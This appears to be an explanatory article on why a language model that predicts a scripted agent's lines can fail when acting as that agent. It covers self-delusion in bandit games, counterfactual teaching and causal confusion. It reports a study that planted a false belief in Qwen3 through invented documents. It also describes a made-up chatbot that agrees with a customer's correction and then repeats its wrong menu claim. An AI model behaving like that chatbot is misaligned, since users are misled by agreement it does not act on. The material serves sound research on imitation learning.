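# Predicting a scripted agent versus behaving as that agent

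## How a model trained to predict dialogue comes to speak in it

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. To build a chat assistant, developers train a model on a very large body of writing, train it further on dialogues in which one speaker is a helpful assistant, and then let it write that speaker's lines in live conversations. The scripted agent is the speaker or actor whose recorded words and actions the model learns to predict, and each recorded example is a demonstration. Predicting the scripted agent is a different task from behaving as it would, and a model can do well at the first and badly at the second. The same difference arises when models are trained on recordings of a driver steering a car or an operator guiding a robot arm.

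### Prediction, loss and sampling

A language model processes a dialogue as one string of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). For example, a visitor asks a library clerk, "Are you open on Sunday?" The clerk replies, "Yes, until four," and the visitor says, "Thanks." At each point in the string, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. A model is a predictor when it does this for a record it did not produce.

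The usual score for a predictor is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that at the start of the clerk's reply the model gives 0.5 to "Yes", then 0.8 to "until", then 0.25 to "four", ignoring punctuation. The losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39. Their sum, 2.30, is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, the probability of the whole reply. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Here it is about 2.15, equivalent to a choice among slightly more than two equally likely tokens each time.

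Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the records. If 70 out of 100 clerks say yes to the Sunday question and 30 say no, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has an expected loss of 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model towards the mix of answers that clerks give, regardless of any particular library's hours.

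To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this loop and the two additions that turn it into a chat program. A turn-taking system stops the loop at the end of the clerk's line and inserts what a real person types, and an opening text sets the scene and shows sample dialogue.

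### From predictor to assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the same account of how developers made early assistants, one of which needed only fourteen sample conversations placed before the user's request. The paper uses "the Assistant" for the character whose turns the model completes, not for the product as a whole. Developers now add post-training, which adjusts the model so that the Assistant's replies are closer to what the developers want. It commonly starts with fine-tuning on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely, often follows, as in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

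Fine-tuning usually counts the loss on the Assistant's turns only. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) gives the formula for a model that also calls software tools:

Loss = −Σ mₜ · log Q(xₜ | everything before xₜ)

Here Q is the model's probability, and mₜ is 1 for a token that the Assistant wrote and 0 for a token from the user or a tool. The model still receives the other speakers' words as context, but the loss doesn't count its predictions of them. No tool runs during this training, because the researchers stored the result of each tool call when they built the dataset. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) excludes both the developer's standing instructions and the user's message from the loss, and one of the two Mellum 2 variants counts only the last Assistant turn, including its reasoning.

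The conventional weighting of prompt and response tokens may not be the best one. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on the two. The conventional weighting did not give the best average score in any of their 15 pairings of model and dataset, and the best weighting beat it by about 6.5% on average. Some of that gain is probably luck, since they used the same benchmarks to pick the best of 35 weightings and to compare it with the conventional one. But a small weight on the prompt often helped.

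The same training method works for roles other than the assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the users' turns from about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. The resulting models simulate a user who opens a conversation, follows up and decides when to stop. Starting from a base model, which has had no post-training, worked better than starting from a model already trained as an assistant.

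### The view of models as simulators

Between 2022 and 2023, several writers described language models as simulators of characters. In September 2022, just before ChatGPT, an essayist known as Janus argued that models like GPT did not fit older categories of AI, such as the oracle that answers questions. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts the argument. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) proposed that predicting a text well involves inferring the beliefs and goals of its likely author. He trained a small model on 10,000 invented encyclopedia articles by three types of author, without labelling the authors. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a second set, and the third believed both. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. Shanahan and colleagues compared a chat model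 to an improvising performer. In a game of twenty questions, the model does not choose an object at the start, and if the player asks it to redo its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Marks and colleagues later developed this idea into the persona selection model, according to which post-training mostly refines one character among many.

Whether a post-trained model still "predicts" its character is an open question. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, published in April 2026, describes a test on an open model from Alibaba. The experimenters trained the model on about 20,000 invented documents stating that Qwen3 holds a particular false belief. If the model were purely predicting its character, it should repeat the error when told it is Qwen3 and avoid it when told it is Claude, a rival assistant. It showed this pattern moderately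 for harmless errors about biochemistry, and much less for errors that could injure a user. The experimenters concluded that the model mostly behaves as the character itself, with some remaining predictor-like behaviour. They also allow that it may simply have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part.

### Policies, observations and interventions

When a program carries out a predictor's guesses, the predictor becomes a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Behaviour cloning means training a policy only by predicting an expert's recorded actions. A trainee waiter would be doing this if they learned the whole job by watching films of an experienced waiter and guessing each next move. Fine-tuning on the Assistant's turns is behaviour cloning with words as the actions. Developers can check the result by its held-out loss, the prediction error on demonstrations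 they kept out of training.

How much an onlooker can learn from an action depends on who chose it. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a neighbour who follows the forecast takes an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. An onlooker who sees the neighbour leave with an umbrella should raise the probability of rain from 0.30 to about 0.79. This is conditioning, or updating beliefs on an observation, written P(rain | umbrella). If the onlooker makes the neighbour take an umbrella, the probability of rain stays at 0.30. This is an intervention, or setting a variable oneself so that it carries no information about its usual causes, written P(rain | do(umbrella)). The probabilities differ because the approaching weather affects both the neighbour's choice, through the forecast, and whether it rains. A hidden factor that influences both an action and what follows it is called a confounder.

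### Why a perfect predictor writing alone makes no mistakes

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Let P stand for the frequencies in the records and Q for the model's probabilities. A model that writes every line itself produces a given text with probability Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · …, with one factor for each token. If Q equals P for the next token after every beginning that occurs in the records, each factor equals the corresponding factor under P, so the model writes each text as often as the records contain it. The model never writes any other beginning, because doing so would require drawing a token of probability zero, so its predictions there do not matter. If 70% of recorded clerks say yes, and 90% of the visitors who hear yes say thanks, then 63% of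 the records contain that pair of lines, and so do 63% of the generated scripts.

The expected log loss on a whole text is the entropy of the records, which no model can reduce, plus a term that measures how far the model's distribution Q is from the records' distribution P. That term is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is lowest when the two distributions are the same.

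In a live dialogue, the Assistant's turns (a) still come from Q, but the replies (o) come from R, the distribution of actual users' and tools' replies. Given the same opening, the dialogue from the Assistant's first turn onwards has probability Q(a₁) · R(o₁ | a₁) · Q(a₂ | a₁, o₁) and so on. If Q and R both match the records, live dialogues have the same distribution as recorded ones. So predicting and acting can differ only if the predictor is imperfect or if users and tools reply to the model differently from how they replied to the scripted agent.

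The second can happen even when the model predicts perfectly. Suppose 70% of libraries open on Sundays and the recorded clerks always knew their own library's hours, but the transcripts never name the library. When a visitor asks whether the library opens on Sundays, the best possible prediction is 70% yes and 30% no. If the model writes the whole script, sampling its answer at those rates causes no problem, because it also writes what the visitor finds on Sunday and can make that match the answer. If it answers visitors at real libraries in the same way, its answer doesn't depend on whether the library is open, so it is right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, while the clerks were always right. The library's real hours are the confounder, since they determined both what the clerk said and what the visitor found. If the model then treats its own "yes" as evidence that the library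 is open, it makes the error researchers call self-delusion.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Shaking the foundations* that acting by sampling an expert's predicted next action is safe only under narrower conditions than those in which prediction works. It is safe, for instance, when the model can see whatever the expert's choice depended on. At the library desk, printing the opening hours at the top of each transcript and each live conversation would meet this condition.

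An imperfect predictor can go wrong even when it writes alone. The essay *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* gives an example in which a designer takes a good model and adds a token that never occurs in real text. The model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step and repeats it forever once it has appeared. The loss on real text rises by only about 0.01 per token, yet a generated text of 1,000 tokens contains the stray token with probability 0.99996. The designer could replace the repetition with any other behaviour without changing the loss, because real text never contains the token. The example is artificial, but the weakness is general. Training scores the model on how well it continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, a mismatch known as exposure bias.

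### Predicting the part, sounding like it and acting as it would

"The model has learned the part" can mean three things. The model may predict the part well, with a low held-out loss on the scripted agent's lines. It may sound like the part, so that a reader mistakes its lines for the scripted agent's. Or it may act as the part would in new situations, including those its own earlier actions created. Naous and colleagues measured something close to each for their simulated users.

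| Simulated user | Perplexity on real users' turns (lower is better) | Detector's score for human writing | Stayed in the user's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-Instruct, an assistant asked to play a user | 36.3 | 0.2% | 63% |
| USP-8b, an earlier simulated user | 30.2 | 78% | 98% |
| UserLM-1b | 10.3 | 79% | 91% |
| UserLM-8b | 7.4 | 80% | 94% |

For the last column, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked for the answer. A model that then gave one had left the user role. The largest difference in the table is between models trained to play the user and models only prompted to, with the trained models doing better. Among the trained models, though, the ranking changes from column to column. USP-8b has four times the perplexity of UserLM-8b but keeps to the role more often. USP-8b was trained on conversations from a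 different collection, which may account for some of its prediction error.

In a larger case from psychology, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments, computing the loss only on the human responses. On people kept out of training, the model's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models. In what they consider arguably a much stronger test, they then fed Centaur its own choices instead of a person's and reported human-like behaviour in three tasks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used the same kind of test and got a different result. After the rewards in one task switched sides, Centaur's choices shifted less than they should have, and in some runs they did not adapt at all. The original Llama model predicted the choices less accurately,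 but came closer to the right pattern when fed its own choices. The two papers also disagree on a two-option gambling task that both teams used.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argued that the model's basic weakness is understanding instructions. An outside researcher told Live Science that their test covered only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with its context intact, but that they had done enough to shift the burden of proof. The easiest evidence for developers to get is a low held-out loss. They need to know when it guarantees that a model put in the scripted agent's place, and receiving replies to its own words, will choose what the scripted agent would have chosen.

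## The two boxes: a model that takes its own choice as evidence

One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues use this game, called prize-or-frog, as a minimal example of a perfect predictor that goes wrong once it acts.

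### Watching the expert and taking the expert's place

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o what they find. The recordings come from this process:

P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

Before the expert moves, the best prediction is 1/2 for each box. If the expert then opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

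P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 · 1) / (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0) = 1

and so P(prize | a = 1) = 1. An onlooker is right to be certain, because this expert never opens the wrong box, and every recording bears that out.

Now the model takes the expert's place without being told where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the program draws one at random, say box 1. The program adds this move to the record and runs the model again. The model makes the same calculation as before and predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1. If the program had drawn box 2, the model would have been equally certain that the prize was there. The true chance is 1/2, because the random draw doesn't depend on where the prize is.

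The correct calculation treats the move as an intervention. The draw picks box 1 with some probability q, which is the same wherever the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 · q) / (1/2 · q + 1/2 · q) = 1/2

The q cancels, and P(prize | do(a = 1)) is 1/2 as well. For any action and any observation that follows it, the two ways of updating are (reading ∝ as "is proportional to"):

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

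P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(a | θ), the expert's probability of choosing a when the hidden fact is θ, drops out, while the factor for the observation stays. Leaving P(a | θ) in is the mistake called self-delusion. With it removed, a model can learn about the hidden fact from what its action led to, but not from having taken the action.

This is an example of a general rule that Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) call truncated factorization in *Causal Machine Learning*. In a causal model, the probability of a whole situation is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Setting a variable by hand removes that variable's factor and leaves the others unchanged, which is why making the neighbour take an umbrella didn't change the chance of rain.

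In a game with a single choice, the mistake does not lower the score. With or without it, the model opens a random box and wins half the time. It does worse than the expert only because it doesn't know where the prize is. The delusion can lower the score when a later decision depends on the belief. For example, if the game offered a hint for a small penalty before the box opened, a model already certain that its chosen box held the prize would turn the hint down.

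### Five arms and an unlucky first pull

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different rates. Ortega and colleagues built one with five arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The recordings include the pulls and payouts but not which arm was best.

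Suppose the model is playing. It pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. Before the pull, each arm had a 0.2 probability of being best. Conditioning on both the pull and the result gives arm 3 a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and each other arm a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The probability that arm 3 is best is 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33. The correct calculation leaves out the expert's 0.6 and 0.1. The weights become 0.05 for arm 3 and 0.15 for each other arm, and the probability is 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.077.

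An unsuccessful pull raises the model's estimate for arm 3 from 0.2 to 0.33, when it should have cut the estimate by more than half. The probability of pulling arm 3 again rises from 0.2 to 0.27 instead of falling to 0.14.

Consider the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is best. Each pull of arm 3 multiplies these odds by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull it if it were the best. A failure multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, so each failed pull doubles them. After five failures in a row, conditioning puts the probability that arm 3 is best at 0.89, while the correct value is about 0.001.

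Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 rounds for each way of treating past pulls, with arm 1 as the best arm.

| How the model treated its past pulls | Arm it pulled most often | Pulls of the best arm in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | Arm 3 (19 of 20) | 0 |
| As evidence | Arm 1 (17 of 20) | 10 |
| As evidence | Arm 2 (14 of 20) | 0 |
| As interventions | Arm 1 (14 of 20) | 9 |
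| As interventions | Arm 1 (8 of 20) | 8 |
| As interventions | Arm 1 (12 of 20) | 8 |

In the first run, arm 3 gave a reward only 5 times in 19 pulls, but the model kept choosing it. The second run shows that the delusion can be harmless if the early pulls happen to favour the correct arm. Six short runs are only an illustration, but they agree with the arithmetic.

The correct procedure is Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits. In each round, the player draws one hypothesis about which arm is best, with probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis, and acts as the expert would if it were true. People usually justify this method by how well it works, but here it follows from the aim of imitating an expert whose knowledge the player lacks, provided that the player updates its beliefs only on the payouts. Under broad conditions, it converges to the expert's policy.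 It isn't necessarily the fastest way to find the best arm, because it never pulls an arm purely to gain information.

### How large the delusion is in practice

These figures come from exact calculation, and a trained network might have learned something else. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, were trained to predict the expert in the same bandit. Averaged over ten training runs, the networks closely matched the exact conditional calculation, both on the expert's recordings and when they played on their own. When playing on their own, they chose the best arm far less often than the expert did.

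The networks had learned their training task. Conditioning on past pulls is the correct way to predict recordings of the expert, and no other rule has a lower expected log loss. After a recorded expert pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, its next pull is arm 3 about 27% of the time. A model that had learned the correct way to act would give arm 3 a probability of 14% and have a higher loss. A developer who chose between the two models by held-out loss would therefore choose the one with the delusion.

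In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied how often the expert errs and how often the feedback on a pull is wrong, and ran 100 games of 2,000 steps at each setting. A player that treated its past pulls as interventions matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information. A player that conditioned on them as evidence matched the expert at some settings but failed badly at others, and a small change in either error rate could make the difference. In one of the failing cases it picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, which Swamy and colleagues call latching, so it was right in only one game in five.

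A short calculation with the bandit above suggests why the border is so sharp. When a model is already almost sure of a wrong arm, its own choices shift the log odds of that arm against the best one by +0.90 in an average round, and the payouts shift them by −0.38, so the false belief grows stronger. If the arms paid with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the payouts would contribute −1.23 and the false belief would fade. The two shifts cancel when the best arm pays about 86% of the time. The model recovers above that rate but can stay wrong forever below it.

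The size of the delusion depends on how much the expert's actions reveal about the hidden fact compared with how much the observations reveal. Vuorio and colleagues expect a large delusion when the expert is consistent and the world is noisy, which is usual with a skilled demonstrator. If the observations reveal the hidden fact, the extra factor makes little difference. Ortega and colleagues accept that the observations are rich enough for this in many domains, and that there is no delusion at all without a hidden fact.

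Both teams also found the problem outside bandits. In one test by Swamy and colleagues, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. The learner could see whether it was above or below the target. The cloned policy performed worse when it was given a memory of the last five steps, because the memory contained the policy's own past actions as well as information that should have helped it work out the target.

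### A menu the model has never seen

Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an invented conversation between a customer and a fast-food chatbot. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the chatbot says cheeseburgers. The customer replies that it's tacos, and the chatbot agrees. When the customer asks again, the chatbot says cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it again and it agrees, but it says cheeseburgers the next time it is asked.

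The hidden fact here is the menu, which recorded staff have read and the chatbot has not, as with the library's opening hours. Suppose the menu is either cheeseburgers, with probability 0.6, or tacos, with probability 0.4, and that recorded staff are right 99% of the time and recorded customers 80% of the time, independently of each other. The chatbot guesses cheeseburgers and the customer says tacos. If the chatbot's guess is treated as a staff member's statement, the odds in favour of cheeseburgers are (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.99 / 0.01) × (0.2 / 0.8), or about 37 to 1, so the probability of cheeseburgers is 97% even after the customer's correction. If the guess is not treated as evidence, the middle factor is removed and the probability is 27%.

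The same applies to single words. Suppose a user supplies the first and third words of a text and the model supplies the second. Before predicting the fourth, the model needs a belief about the information that only the user has. That belief should draw on the first and third words but leave out the factor for the second, because the model wrote that word without access to the user's information. A standard language model has no way to mark which words it wrote. Ortega and colleagues say that a word the model observes and the same word as an intervention are best treated as two separate symbols. Three binary words give 8 possible pasts to learn from if all are observed, and 64 if each may be either observed or an intervention.

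The speaker labels in chat transcripts don't solve this problem. In the training data, the assistant's label precedes text by someone who may have known the answer, so the model learns to treat text after that label as reliable. A model's wrong guesses can also end up on the web, where a later model may train on them as though people had written them, and so treat them as evidence.

The menu conversation is made up, and it shows what the mathematics permits without showing how often real assistants do it.

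### Letting the model act and then asking the expert

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is counterfactual teaching. It needs an expert who is present during training and who knows the hidden fact. In the bandit, one training session goes as follows:

1. The trainer picks the best arm at random and tells the expert but not the model.
2. The model gives a probability to each arm the expert might pull.
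3. The program draws an arm according to those probabilities and pulls it.
4. The expert then states which arm they would have pulled at that point. The model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that arm.
5. The trainer discards the expert's answer. The arm that the model pulled pays out or doesn't, and this result goes into the history.
6. The model predicts the payout too, with the usual log loss, and the next round begins from step 2.

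The score in step 4 depends only on how much probability the model gave to the expert's choice, not on whether the model's own pull was good. The history, however, contains the model's pulls but not the expert's.

Counting cases shows that this removes the delusion. Suppose there are 10,000 recordings of the expert, and arm 3 is the best arm in 2,000 of them. The expert starts with arm 3 in 1,200 of those 2,000 and gets nothing in 300 of the 1,200. In the other 8,000 recordings, the expert starts with arm 3 in 800 and gets nothing in 600 of those. So among the 900 recordings that begin with a failed pull of arm 3, arm 3 is the best in 300, or one third. Now suppose there are 10,000 teaching sessions, and the model starts with arm 3 in 2,000 of them. Because the model chooses without knowing which arm is best, arm 3 is the best in only 400 of those 2,000. The pull fails in 100 of those 400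 and in 1,200 of the other 1,600. So among the 1,300 sessions that begin with a failed pull of arm 3, arm 3 is the best in 100, or 0.077.

Both sets of data contain the same history, but the underlying frequencies differ. A model trained on either set to minimise log loss will learn the frequency in that set. The frequency in the teaching sessions is the correct one for acting, so a model trained on them needs no special mechanism for handling causes.

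In the restaurant example, the expert would be a staff member who has the menu. When the chatbot says cheeseburgers, the staff member notes that the answer should have been tacos, but the conversation continues from the chatbot's answer. Over many sessions with different menus, the chatbot would learn to rely on customers' corrections about the menu rather than on its own earlier statements.

The procedure resembles DAgger, an older method that also collects an expert's answers about situations the learner's own actions led to. DAgger was designed to correct an imperfect imitator's mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so it helps less as the imitator's predictions improve. When there is a hidden factor, however, even a perfect predictor with unlimited data still needs the expert's answers. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests first training the model on recordings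 to learn the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, which takes most of the data, and then removing the delusion in a smaller round of retraining.

### Why more recordings do not help

Developers often have a large archive of demonstrations and no expert to question. They can run counterfactual teaching from the archive, by letting the model choose and then looking up what the expert did, only as long as the model's choice matches the recorded one. If the expert opened box 1 and found the prize, but the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. The trainer could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but in that recording the prize was in box 2. Every recording in the archive ends with a prize, so a model trained this way would never find a frog.

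A larger archive would have the same gap. In the bandit, more recordings would make the estimate of one third more precise but would not move it towards 0.077.

Ortega and colleagues mention a second game, in which someone fills the boxes after the choice and always puts the prize in the chosen one. Its recordings are identical to those of the first game: each box is chosen half the time, and the chosen box always holds the prize. But a player who chooses at random always wins the second game and wins the first only half the time. No analysis of the recordings alone can therefore show which game the model will be playing. That requires outside information, such as knowledge of what causes what. The paper leaves learning from an archive alone as an open problem.

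Vuorio and colleagues found one set of assumptions under which a learner can imitate the expert without using its own choices as evidence. The hidden factor must stay the same throughout each recording, and each recording must be infinitely long and include every action in every situation infinitely often. In the bandit, such a recording shows how often each arm pays, and therefore which arm is best. The learner can compare its own payouts with those in each recording, give more weight to the recordings that match, and imitate the expert's behavior in those. The two-box game breaks these assumptions because each recording stops after one choice and the expert never opens the wrong box.

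Real recordings are finite, so the method they tested lets the learner act in the environment. One network learns to identify the hidden factor from how the environment responds to the learner's own actions, which can't contain the expert's knowledge. It then labels the expert's recordings with its estimates, and a second network learns to imitate the expert from the labeled recordings. In the bandit, this came close to the correct policy. They also tested it on three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft whose left and right engine controls may be swapped. It clearly beat plain cloning in all three. It did as well as DAgger, which could query the expert, in two of the tasks and came close in the third. The method required extra training and access to the environment, but the expert didn't have to be available.

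### Conditions for imitating an expert who sees more

Researchers have separately studied when imitation can work if the expert has information that the learner lacks. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the goal as finding a policy that performs at least as well as the demonstrator, even though the learner never sees the reward.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a learner that uses drone footage of a motorway to copy how drivers accelerate. The drivers also watch the tail light of the car in front, which the drones can't see. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always scores 1, while a learner that perfectly reproduces the driver's choices, given everything in the footage, scores 0.5 on average. Because there is only one decision, the learner has no past action to misread,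 and the loss comes entirely from not seeing the tail light.

They also prove exactly when a learner can be sure of matching the expert in a single decision, given a diagram of what causes what. The learner must be able to see a set of things that accounts for every link between the action and the outcome, apart from the action's own effect. It can then match the expert by cloning the expert's choices given that set. The condition fails for the tail light, which influences both the driver and the outcome. It would hold if the light influenced only the driver's choice, because a hidden reason for the expert's choice is harmless when nothing else depends on it.

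*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the condition to tasks with several decisions. Checking it becomes impractical when a task has a thousand steps. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) made it practical by using only a fixed window of recent steps. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in unrecorded wind. The expert has the robot's true heading, but the learner has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. A plain imitator learns to rely on the compass because its reading correlates with the expert's turns, and it steers into walls when the wind changes. The paper's method uses the causal diagram to exclude the compass and keep the robot's position, joint angles and speed.

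Across their tasks, the two new methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate, while imitators that ignored the causal diagram mostly failed. The correct inputs were not enough on their own. Plain cloning with them reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71% in a large one and 31% in a longer task with a humanoid robot, because small errors built up. The new methods also let the learner practise in the environment. They still need someone to supply the causal diagram, which is realistic for a robot whose sensors the designers know but much harder for the reasons behind what people write.

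Other researchers have tried to learn from a fixed archive by assuming more about the hidden factors. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate information only the expert has from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. In their example of airline pricing, experts know about seasonal demand, which the records omit, while fluctuating costs affect the recorded prices without the experts' knowledge. If the noise adds to the action and dies away after a known number of steps, older parts of the history are unaffected by the current noise. Instrumental-variable regression, a method from economics, can then use the older history to filter out the noise.

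This removes the bias caused by the noise, but it may not cure self-delusion. The policy that Shao and colleagues aim for averages over the expert's hidden knowledge given the whole recorded history, which includes the expert's past actions. Without any noise, in the five-armed bandit, this would be the same conditional policy that keeps choosing a wrong arm.

### Experts who find things out on the record

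Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn to experiment by watching others do it, as a student might learn from a textbook of past experiments. Their paper, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, is the most direct challenge to pessimism about learning from recordings.

Their simplest test has five variables, A to E, with causal links that change in every episode. An expert sets each variable in turn and observes the effect on the others. A signal then indicates one variable to maximise, and the expert uses the results to choose the best intervention. The researchers trained a model by behaviour cloning, using only expert episodes in which D had no effect on E, even indirectly. They then let the model act in new episodes where D was the main influence on E. It carried out the experiments, found the link and used it, earning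 close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value.

Cloning is safe here, unlike in the two-box case, because the expert has no initial knowledge of the hidden causal links that the model lacks. The model had only recordings, but the expert starts each episode equally ignorant and chooses actions using only results that appear in them. The probability of each action given the history is therefore the same whatever the hidden links are, so the factor P(a | θ) cancels out of the calculation, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

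The same change would fix the bandit example. If the recorded player had started without knowing the best arm and had worked it out from the payouts, a model could behave correctly by copying the recordings. This suggests recording demonstrations by experts who look things up or test them during the demonstration. The chatbot would learn to check the menu from transcripts in which restaurant staff check it before answering, but would learn to sound sure from transcripts in which they answer from memory.

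Lampinen and colleagues say that their work complements that of Ortega's team and that hidden confounders remain a problem for passive learners. They expect models with some active training to be more robust. Their causal systems were also small, with few possible experiments.

They found that explanations can sometimes supply information that the actions leave out. In another task, the object that earned a reward stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the recordings were not enough to determine which feature mattered. Some models also learned to predict a one-sentence explanation that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. When the researchers later separated the features, those models chose objects by the feature their explanations had mentioned.

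The 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, trained only to predict text, showed a similar dependence on explanations. The researchers gave it four worked examples of a game in which the player experiments to find out which feature matters. The answer in those examples was always one of two features. The model could find the answer when it was the third feature if the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not if they included only the actions and results.

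## The brake light: a copied action with the wrong cause

A cloned policy can fail even when it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

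This is called causal confusion, which means learning to act on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. The two networks are an illustration, and the actual experiments use simulated robots and video games.

### Why the recordings favour the light

In a hypothetical drive of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for five pedestrians, for 20 frames each time. The brake light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier.

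| Pedestrian ahead | Brake light | Frames | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 95 | Brakes |
| Yes | Off | 5 | Brakes |
| No | On | 5 | Doesn't brake |
| No | Off | 895 | Doesn't brake |

A network that ignores the road and brakes whenever the light is on predicts 990 of these frames correctly. A network that looks only for pedestrians, but misjudges one frame in fifty, predicts 980. Held-out recordings contain the four combinations in about the same proportions, so the first network scores higher on them too. On the road, the network that follows the light never brakes, because the light is off when the trip starts and only the network's own braking could turn it on.

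What was on the road and what the driver did in the previous moment affect everything in the current frame, including the pedestrian's position and the brake light. The pedestrian's position affects the driver's next action, but the light does not. The light and the action are correlated only because both depend on what came before.

In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is 0.95. If a mechanic rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would still brake in only 10% of frames, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 0.10. Letting the network drive has a similar effect, because the light then shows the network's braking instead of the expert's. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can predict the expert correctly under every such intervention only if it has the right causal graph, the diagram of which inputs influence the action.

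### Better prediction and worse control

To produce the fault on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of some standard test tasks. These were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

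All the networks had almost no prediction error on held-out recordings. The networks trained without the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had lower held-out loss but also earned a lower reward.

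The same reversal had already appeared in a driving study with no planted cue. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks on 2.5 million frames of the built-in autopilot driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks received a camera image and an overhead sketch of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the sketch also showed the path the car had just taken. Each network then drove ten times in each of eight new places, and the autopilot took over whenever the car was stuck for 30 seconds.

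| Overhead sketch | Car's own past path | Held-out loss | Average distance between takeovers | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | Hidden | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Shown | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North always up | Hidden | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Shown | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

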